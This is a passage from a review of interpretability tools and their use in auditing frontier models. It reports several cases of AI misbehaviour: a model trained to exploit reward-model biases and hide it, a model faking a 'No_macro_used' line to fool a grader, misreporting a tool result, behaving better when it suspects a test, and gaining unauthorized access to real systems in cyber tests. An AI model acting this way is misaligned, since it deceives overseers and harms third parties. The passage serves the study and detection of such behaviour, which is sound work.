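Researchers can avoid these problems by testing the methods on networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. Tracr's weights look quite different from those that training produces, so Rohan Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench in 2024 by training networks to carry out chosen circuits. If a method fails on such a network, that is strong evidence against it, but success is less informative because large language models may not be organized as neatly.

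MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods on ordinary pretrained models. This makes it more realistic, but its answers are partly hypotheses. One hypothesis is that when a model adds two-digit numbers such as 27 and 64, it works out separately that the last digits add up to more than 9, and so carries a 1. If so, patching in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the usual rotations didn't produce a direction that had this effect.

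In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues did find an apparent match for the carry with their slightly more flexible maps, but several checks suggested it was another false match. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random dimensions had almost no effect either. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model could have compensated. But the researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, and such changes are unrelated to carrying. On a benchmark that measured only whether the patch worked, this method would have looked like an improvement.

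Benchmarks for SAEs have similar problems. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six measures in SAEBench. Chanin ran each measure repeatedly on the same SAE to see how much its score varied by chance, and tracked the scores as SAEs trained. Where possible, he also checked the scores against the ground truth in artificial data built from 16,384 known features.

Two of the measures did badly enough that Chanin recommends not using them:

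- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for example from data in which all doctors are men. It removes the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* trains a classifier for each of several related categories, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that the others suffer less.

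When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data, he also built a perfect dictionary from the true features. With 10 latents removed, a standard setting, this dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. With 500 removed, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse on this test (correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for each feature, so removing hundreds mostly removes latents unrelated to the bias.

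Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the truth at the standard setting (−0.03), and it was very noisy. With 50 latents removed, an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored 0.094 on average, but the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 before anyone could be confident that the difference was real. Both of these measures use only two datasets.

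The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text. This version uses 113 datasets, and a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs' scores is meaningful when the classifier may use five latents. On artificial data, ordinary sparse probing also reflected the SAEs' true quality fairly well, but it stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. Nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on one version of the test, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

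Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27 scores, a different variant scored best in each round of training, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have published the wrong one as an improvement.

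Automatic label scores varied little when Chanin repeated them, but he couldn't compare them with the truth, because the artificial data contain no language for labels to describe. The scores' consistency is therefore weak evidence that they measure the right thing.

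## Explanations of activations in plain language, and how far they can be trusted

Researchers usually label latents and neurons after finding them, and when EleutherAI tried to rebuild activations from such labels, the model's performance collapsed. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that trains the descriptions for this task. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short pieces of English, then turns the English back into an activation. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a similar method. The text is much easier to read than a list of latents or an attribution graph, but its fluency also makes it easy to believe when it is wrong.

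### How the round trip works

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study, each trained further for a new job. For one activation, h, the process goes as follows:

1. The researchers record h at a single layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h, multiplied by a constant, where the model would normally receive the vector for a token. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, z.
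3. The second copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that h came from. It reads z without seeing h, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess, AR(z).

Training tries to minimize the average of

||h − AR(z)||²

and the usual score is the same explained variance as for SAEs, with AR(z) as the reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the explained variance was typically about 0.3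 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activation contained.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. If one leads to a reconstruction error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes text like the first more likely. The reconstructor also trains on the new explanations, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. For three Claude models, this stage raised explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

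### A rhyme and a reply in Russian

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme. At the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, although the model hadn't started the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them.

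This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some results were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Steering the model with the difference between the original and edited explanations produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction, even though the edit didn't name any number for the model to repeat. They take this as evidence that the NLA captured what the model believed about its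 reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, would respond to the steering in the same way. The model's original tendency to give even numbers was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The NLA was more useful in a case where nobody knew the answer beforehand. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations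 repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses hadn't, and they later found some. This is better evidence than the steering results, because anyone can recognize the fault in the data without trusting the NLA. It confirms the researchers' hypothesis about the cause, but not every sentence in the NLA's explanations that led them to it. Published cases like this one also can't show how often NLA explanations lead researchers to a wrong cause.

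### What reconstruction rewards

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a thing from describing it. If someone tells a guest to stop at the house with the oak tree, the guest may find the right house even though the tree is a maple. Likewise, an explanation can lead the reconstructor to the right activation but be wrong about what that activation represents.

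NLA explanations contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. Claims that recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and looking for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

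Four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did worse on a stricter test. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The test compares claims only with the text, so a correct claim about what the model was planning could count as unsupported.

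Given only one of the same explanations, a language model could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So a reader may learn a lot about a passage from an explanation even if most of the explanation's individual claims are wrong.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, and that the writing in the explanations got worse.

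They also found that the reward can miss true information in an explanation. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must still give a single answer. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Guessing "right" without any explanation also gives an average of 2, so the explanation adds nothing to the reward.

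Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps distinguish them. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims. But the training still doesn't check claims against the text, so it can reward unsupported ones too.

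### Starting from false summaries

The warm start matters a great deal. Researchers retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, starting from summaries that Claude had been asked to make related to the text but false. They compared it with an NLA that started from ordinary summaries, and Claude scored how many of the claims in the explanations were true of the text.

| Claude's summaries | Explained variance after warm start | Explained variance at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
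| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs had nearly the same reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's output was implausible. Someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to distrust one NLA more than the other. Lek and colleagues note that different warm starts can give similar reconstruction and very different plausibility.

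Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the researchers added the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage, to the end of every summary, and the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same in every explanation uses up space without giving the reconstructor any information about a particular activation, whereas a false statement that varies with the text can still carry information.

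Much of that information may be in a small part of the explanation. The summaries end by describing the last token, and Claude usually quoted it correctly even when it was trying to write falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only this final part reached an explained variance of 0.67. These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims but had a lower explained variance, 0.61, which is another reason not to use explained variance as a measure of truth.

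### Whether a false detail lowers the score

Researchers could check explanations one claim at a time if deleting a true claim reliably damaged the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting individual claims and found this pattern on average, but the results were too noisy to show much about any single explanation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) audited Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a related test often missed a topic that was known to be in the activation. Still, reconstruction stayed accurate after paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly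 on the gist.

According to Dingeto, verbalizers invent details because the activation often doesn't contain the real ones. Probes recovered the gist about three times as accurately as specific facts, so a verbalizer that has learned to write in specifics has to make them up. On this account, asking for more careful wording wouldn't help when a name or number is missing from the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's own reconstructor could distinguish the right explanation of an activation from wrong ones. It picked the right explanation in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were explanations of activations from other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the right explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is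 little or no better than guessing.

A human reader would probably find this harder, since the judge could compare each explanation with the actual activation. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's explanation as the true one. When the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. The test also covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Auditors mostly care about what a model intends or believes, and nobody has a comparable set of known answers for that.

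The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which "king" reliably means something unrelated to kings. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on small artificial datasets where the true content was known. The paired reconstructor depended on certain false words, but a separately trained one mostly didn't. Larger NLAs haven't shown this so far. In Anthropic's tests, shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and Denamganaï also found that a rewrite with the same meaning had very little effect. The words in these explanations therefore seem to have roughly their ordinary meanings, even where the explanations are false.

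### Activation oracles

A researcher doesn't control what an NLA writes about, so its explanation may never mention the property they are interested in. With an activation oracle, the researcher asks a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and a language model answers it from the activation.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers might give an assistant a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, record activations from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to answer questions about how the assistant behaves. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction. Researchers first train some oracles on a simpler task, reproducing the words that came just before an activation.

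The known answers give oracles supervision that NLAs lack, but they also limit the training to properties that someone can label. To answer whether a model has a hidden goal, an oracle has to generalize from questions about much more ordinary things. Questions can also hint at their answers. Asking an oracle whether the user is Russian suggests that the answer might be yes, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian without being asked about it.

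Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their NLAs and from simpler starting points. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10 percentage points. One oracle gave a confident but invented explanation of the model's answer about electronic locks, based on how memorable a brand name was. The set of training questions was narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) accepts that oracles have clear limits but still recommends them for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned one line of reasoning for another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that oracles, NLAs and SAEs have all helped auditors discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

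### Reading out words with the J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to produce a ranked list of tokens. No language model writes this output, so it can't be made up in the same way. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens as a way to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words.

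To build the matrix for layer l, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation there would change the model's final-layer activations, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

They then apply J(l) to an activation, rescale the result, and use the model's own output matrix to turn it into a score for every token. The average matters because a measurement from a single text would also reflect what the model happens to be doing with a concept in that text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l) and applies the output matrix directly. It works fairly well near the end of a model but badly in earlier layers.

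Researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

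The model seems to work out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If swapping the animal worked only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The J-lens is much less expressive than an NLA. It can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, although researchers are working on extensions. It also doesn't show how the concepts are related. For the unexpected Russian reply, a high score for "Russian" wouldn't show whether the word applied to the user, the vodka or the language of the answer.

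The J-lens also covers only part of what a model computes. The researchers use the term J-space for everything that a small number of J-lens directions can combine to represent. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers split their representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%.

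Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens readings for all of these tasks, including the continuation, which the swap did not affect.

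A J-lens reading can include concepts that don't affect the task, and it can also leave out concepts that do. When a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no line lengths appeared in the J-lens. They appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were.

### Replications and newer lenses

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to build the matrix. The reviewer found the experiments on unstated middle steps especially convincing, and considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less clearly useful for confirming them. In a comment on the review, a reader described using the J-lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690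 for a classifier that only counted words. This lead was smaller than the minimum the reader had set in advance.

The J-lens did worse on GPT-2, a much smaller model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and using five times as many texts to build the matrix barely changed the result. The model's size may be part of the reason. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a successor that outperformed the J-lens on most of the models tested, by more on the larger ones, but had no advantage on the smallest.

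The R-lens changes how the matrix is calculated, using the same kind of simplification that Arora and colleagues used to trace neurons, so that errors build up less over many layers. When a model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, and the J-lens didn't until layer 20. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first in an early layer where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In most models, removing the R-lens directions for unstated middle steps harmed the answers more than removing the J-lens directions did, so the clearer readings seem to reflect something the models use.

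In October 2026, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, developed in its fellows programme. Some positions in a text give very noisy measurements, which distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens's improvement and filters out meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it showed unstated middle steps more reliably than either predecessor. Its output is still a list of words, though, so it is no better at showing how the concepts are related.

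### Predicting what a model will do

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when it will change. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of values that randomNum(10, 2) returns in a short program, giving 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

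They collected many such edits, some of which changed the model's behaviour and some of which didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which were which from the transcript, either alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions on either model they studied. Two other companies' models did no better with the tools, and neither did an AI agent's overnight search for better prompts and settings. (The test didn't include the J-lens, or steering and patching, which would have let the predictor come close to simply running the experiment.)

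The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorized association, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Training them to reconstruct activations better may not fix this, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily mean better reconstruction of behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's text included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to infer the cause from both concepts appearing together, much as it could have done from the transcript.

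## What internal readings have added to audits of frontier models

Auditors try to find out whether a model has problems that nobody has described yet, and what caused them. They mostly question the model, put it through staged scenarios and read the transcripts. Reading activations as well is worthwhile only if it reveals something these methods miss, and a finding is more convincing if someone can confirm it without the tool that produced it.

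### A planted objective

Scoring an audit requires knowing what there was to find, so Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained it to respond in whatever ways it had been taught that reward models score highly. (A reward model automatically rates a model's answers during training.) They first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

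Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

This is weak evidence for interpretability, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success depended crucially on the data. Someone who finds a strange paper about reward models in a model's training data can guess a lot about the model without examining its activations.

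A later study led by Trenton Bricken replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text without the planted documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor, with various combinations of tools, and had to report the model's odd behaviours and their root cause. A report counted as a success only if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented flaw in reward models, so noticing a behaviour such as the chocolate wasn't enough.

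| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Only the early training data, which held the planted documents | No benefit, since searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA on the answer. The explanations described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate with the other biases.

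The NLA helped agents explain why the model had its biases, which they couldn't easily learn by watching its behaviour, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

Agents that could search only the early data did better than agents that could search everything, and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The agents with all the data assumed that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, and mostly looked there.

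The NLA's success is harder to interpret because the half that writes explanations started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the Oxford paper. It might have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and filled in the rest from information in its weights. In that case, the tip would be just as useful to an auditor, who could build an NLA from a production model in the same way, but it would be weaker evidence that the audited model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

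The researchers also knew from earlier work where in the model to look. They trained the NLA just before the middle, where that work had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model behind them. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have to try several layers or happen to choose the right one.

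Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rubric from the earlier study. It gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this and adjusted it until the automatic grader's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. This seems fair, but the win rates now depend partly on what the researchers accept as internal evidence.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported another test, which showed that the company's pre-deployment audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch, and real models might have flaws that no one thought to plant in a test.

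### What happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped recognizing tests

Auditors of a real model don't know in advance what they should find. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opened with the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, which might have been why it behaved well. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

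The most worrying interpretation is that the model already had a tendency to misbehave, and that its internal representation of being watched suppressed it. If so, the steering revealed a tendency that the original tests couldn't.

The steering might also have caused the misbehaviour. A direction that represents "this is a test" could also represent suspicion that a story is contrived, or a sense that care is needed. Suppressing it would then make the model less careful, even in situations it believed were real. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show whether steering simply damages the model, but it can't separate awareness of a test from caution if the model represents both along the same direction.

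Some of Anthropic's later data suggest a better check. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in nine alignment tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts with an NLA and found almost no awareness in six of the tests even before steering. If steering makes a model misbehave more in tests like those six, suppressed awareness is unlikely to be the cause. That worrying explanation becomes more plausible if the increase appears only in the other three.

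Researchers could also make the tests more realistic without changing the activations. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount, the increase would be hard to attribute to steering. Rewriting the prompts can also have side effects, but they would differ from those of steering, so agreement between the two methods would be fairly strong evidence.

The experiment shows that the 0% depended on something inside the model that could be different outside the test. That is a good reason not to assume the 0% would hold there, even if the steering itself caused much of the increase to 8%. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with users, because the scenarios were designed to bring out bad behaviour and ordinary use doesn't involve steering.

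### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

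NLAs often invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a way to check this kind of reading without knowing what the model believed. They changed things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious and tested whether the readings changed in the same direction.

For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response. A language model then graded the explanations, and a transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation. The grader had to distinguish recognizing a test of an AI from recognizing an exam question, so "this is a safety evaluation context" counted but "Indian chemistry exam format" didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

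The researchers first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged suspicion of a test in 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Taking that 4% as a rough noise level, the researchers looked for tests with a rate above 5% and found 10 out of 16. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of written suspicions exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. On a well-known software benchmark, the NLA's explanations sometimes included the benchmark's name.

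The noise level is uncertain, however, because two in 50 transcripts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A test result only slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence. The researchers also checked ordinary user conversations and a harder group that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. Rates were low in both groups, which makes it less likely that the NLA was merely reacting to unpleasant subjects.

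As their next check, they steered the model. They built a direction from the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. Adding this direction increased the NLA's readings of awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced them. The increase mostly shows that the NLA can read a signal the researchers have just added. The decrease is more informative, because steering could only remove awareness that was already in the readings.

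They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made something in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings of awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several differences were within the noise.

The three checks make it hard to dismiss the readings as inventions, but they are weaker evidence of what the model *believes*. Rewriting a benchmark question to look natural removes signs that it is a benchmark, so the readings should fall even if the NLA detects only that the text looks like one. Even if the model knows that a question looks like a benchmark, the NLA readings by themselves don't show that it changes its behaviour as a result.

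The rates are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. If a transcript counts as aware when any of 50 tokens does, and the tokens are independent, about one aware token in 225 is enough to produce a 20% rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in its responses. Sampling accounts for part of the gap. If the relevant passage takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the suspicion was also missing from the explanations at tokens right next to where the model wrote it, which sampling can't explain.

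A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that rereads the whole conversation might notice clues it hadn't put together at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither shows that the NLA did better than asking the model, and the researchers say a probe might also work.

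### A rigged tool and an imagined grader

Internal readings also helped with two odd behaviours found during audits. In the first, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately. An automated behavioural audit had already found this, so the open question was whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

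The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then looked back at that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, in which latents for "ends in 91" from before the tool call outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

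The graph is good confirmation of where 491 came from. It doesn't confirm the milder view of the model's intentions, which depends on the absence of deception from the NLA's earlier output. That absence is weak evidence, because the NLA's output also omitted evaluation awareness right beside a written statement of it.

The other case came from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. During training, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer sequences of code), but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how a grader would mark the work and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader, though it mentioned none of this in what it wrote.

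A careful reader of the script could see that the line was false. The NLA added a motive, which would help a company decide what to fix, because a model that has lost track of its own code needs different training from one that is trying to fool a grader. But the motive is much harder to confirm than the false line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the odd-number experiment, which used Opus 4.6 and an artificial prompt. The experiment makes it more plausible that a model can silently take a grader into account, but it didn't test what Mythos Preview was doing in this script.

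### Investigating real break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious behaviour. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

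Investigators found the incidents by searching text. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it missed a group that also turned out to involve internet access. That group contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that contained signs such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

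The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident in August 2026. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

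Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into both investigations. How bad the behaviour was depends partly on what the model believed. In the four break-ins, recognizing a real company's system and carrying on would be much worse than mistaking it for a simulation. The model could type the same commands in either case, and its written reasoning might not show what it believed, particularly if it had talked itself into believing that everything was simulated.

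Judging by the checks on Opus 4.6, readings of evaluation awareness can help with this question by indicating that a model represented one transcript as more test-like than another, but they can't yet show how confident the model was that it was being tested when it broke in. Investigators can also rerun the same situation with clearer signs that the target is real and check whether the model stops, which doesn't require any internal reading.

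Anthropic also had a diagnosis before it finished its in-depth analyses. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. So Anthropic didn't need the finished investigations to discover the incidents or reach its main explanation, though internal readings may have sharpened the account of what went wrong.

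### Monitors that run in production

Investigators work on transcripts after something has happened, but a monitor checks a model while people are using it, so it can catch problems nobody has thought to investigate. By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

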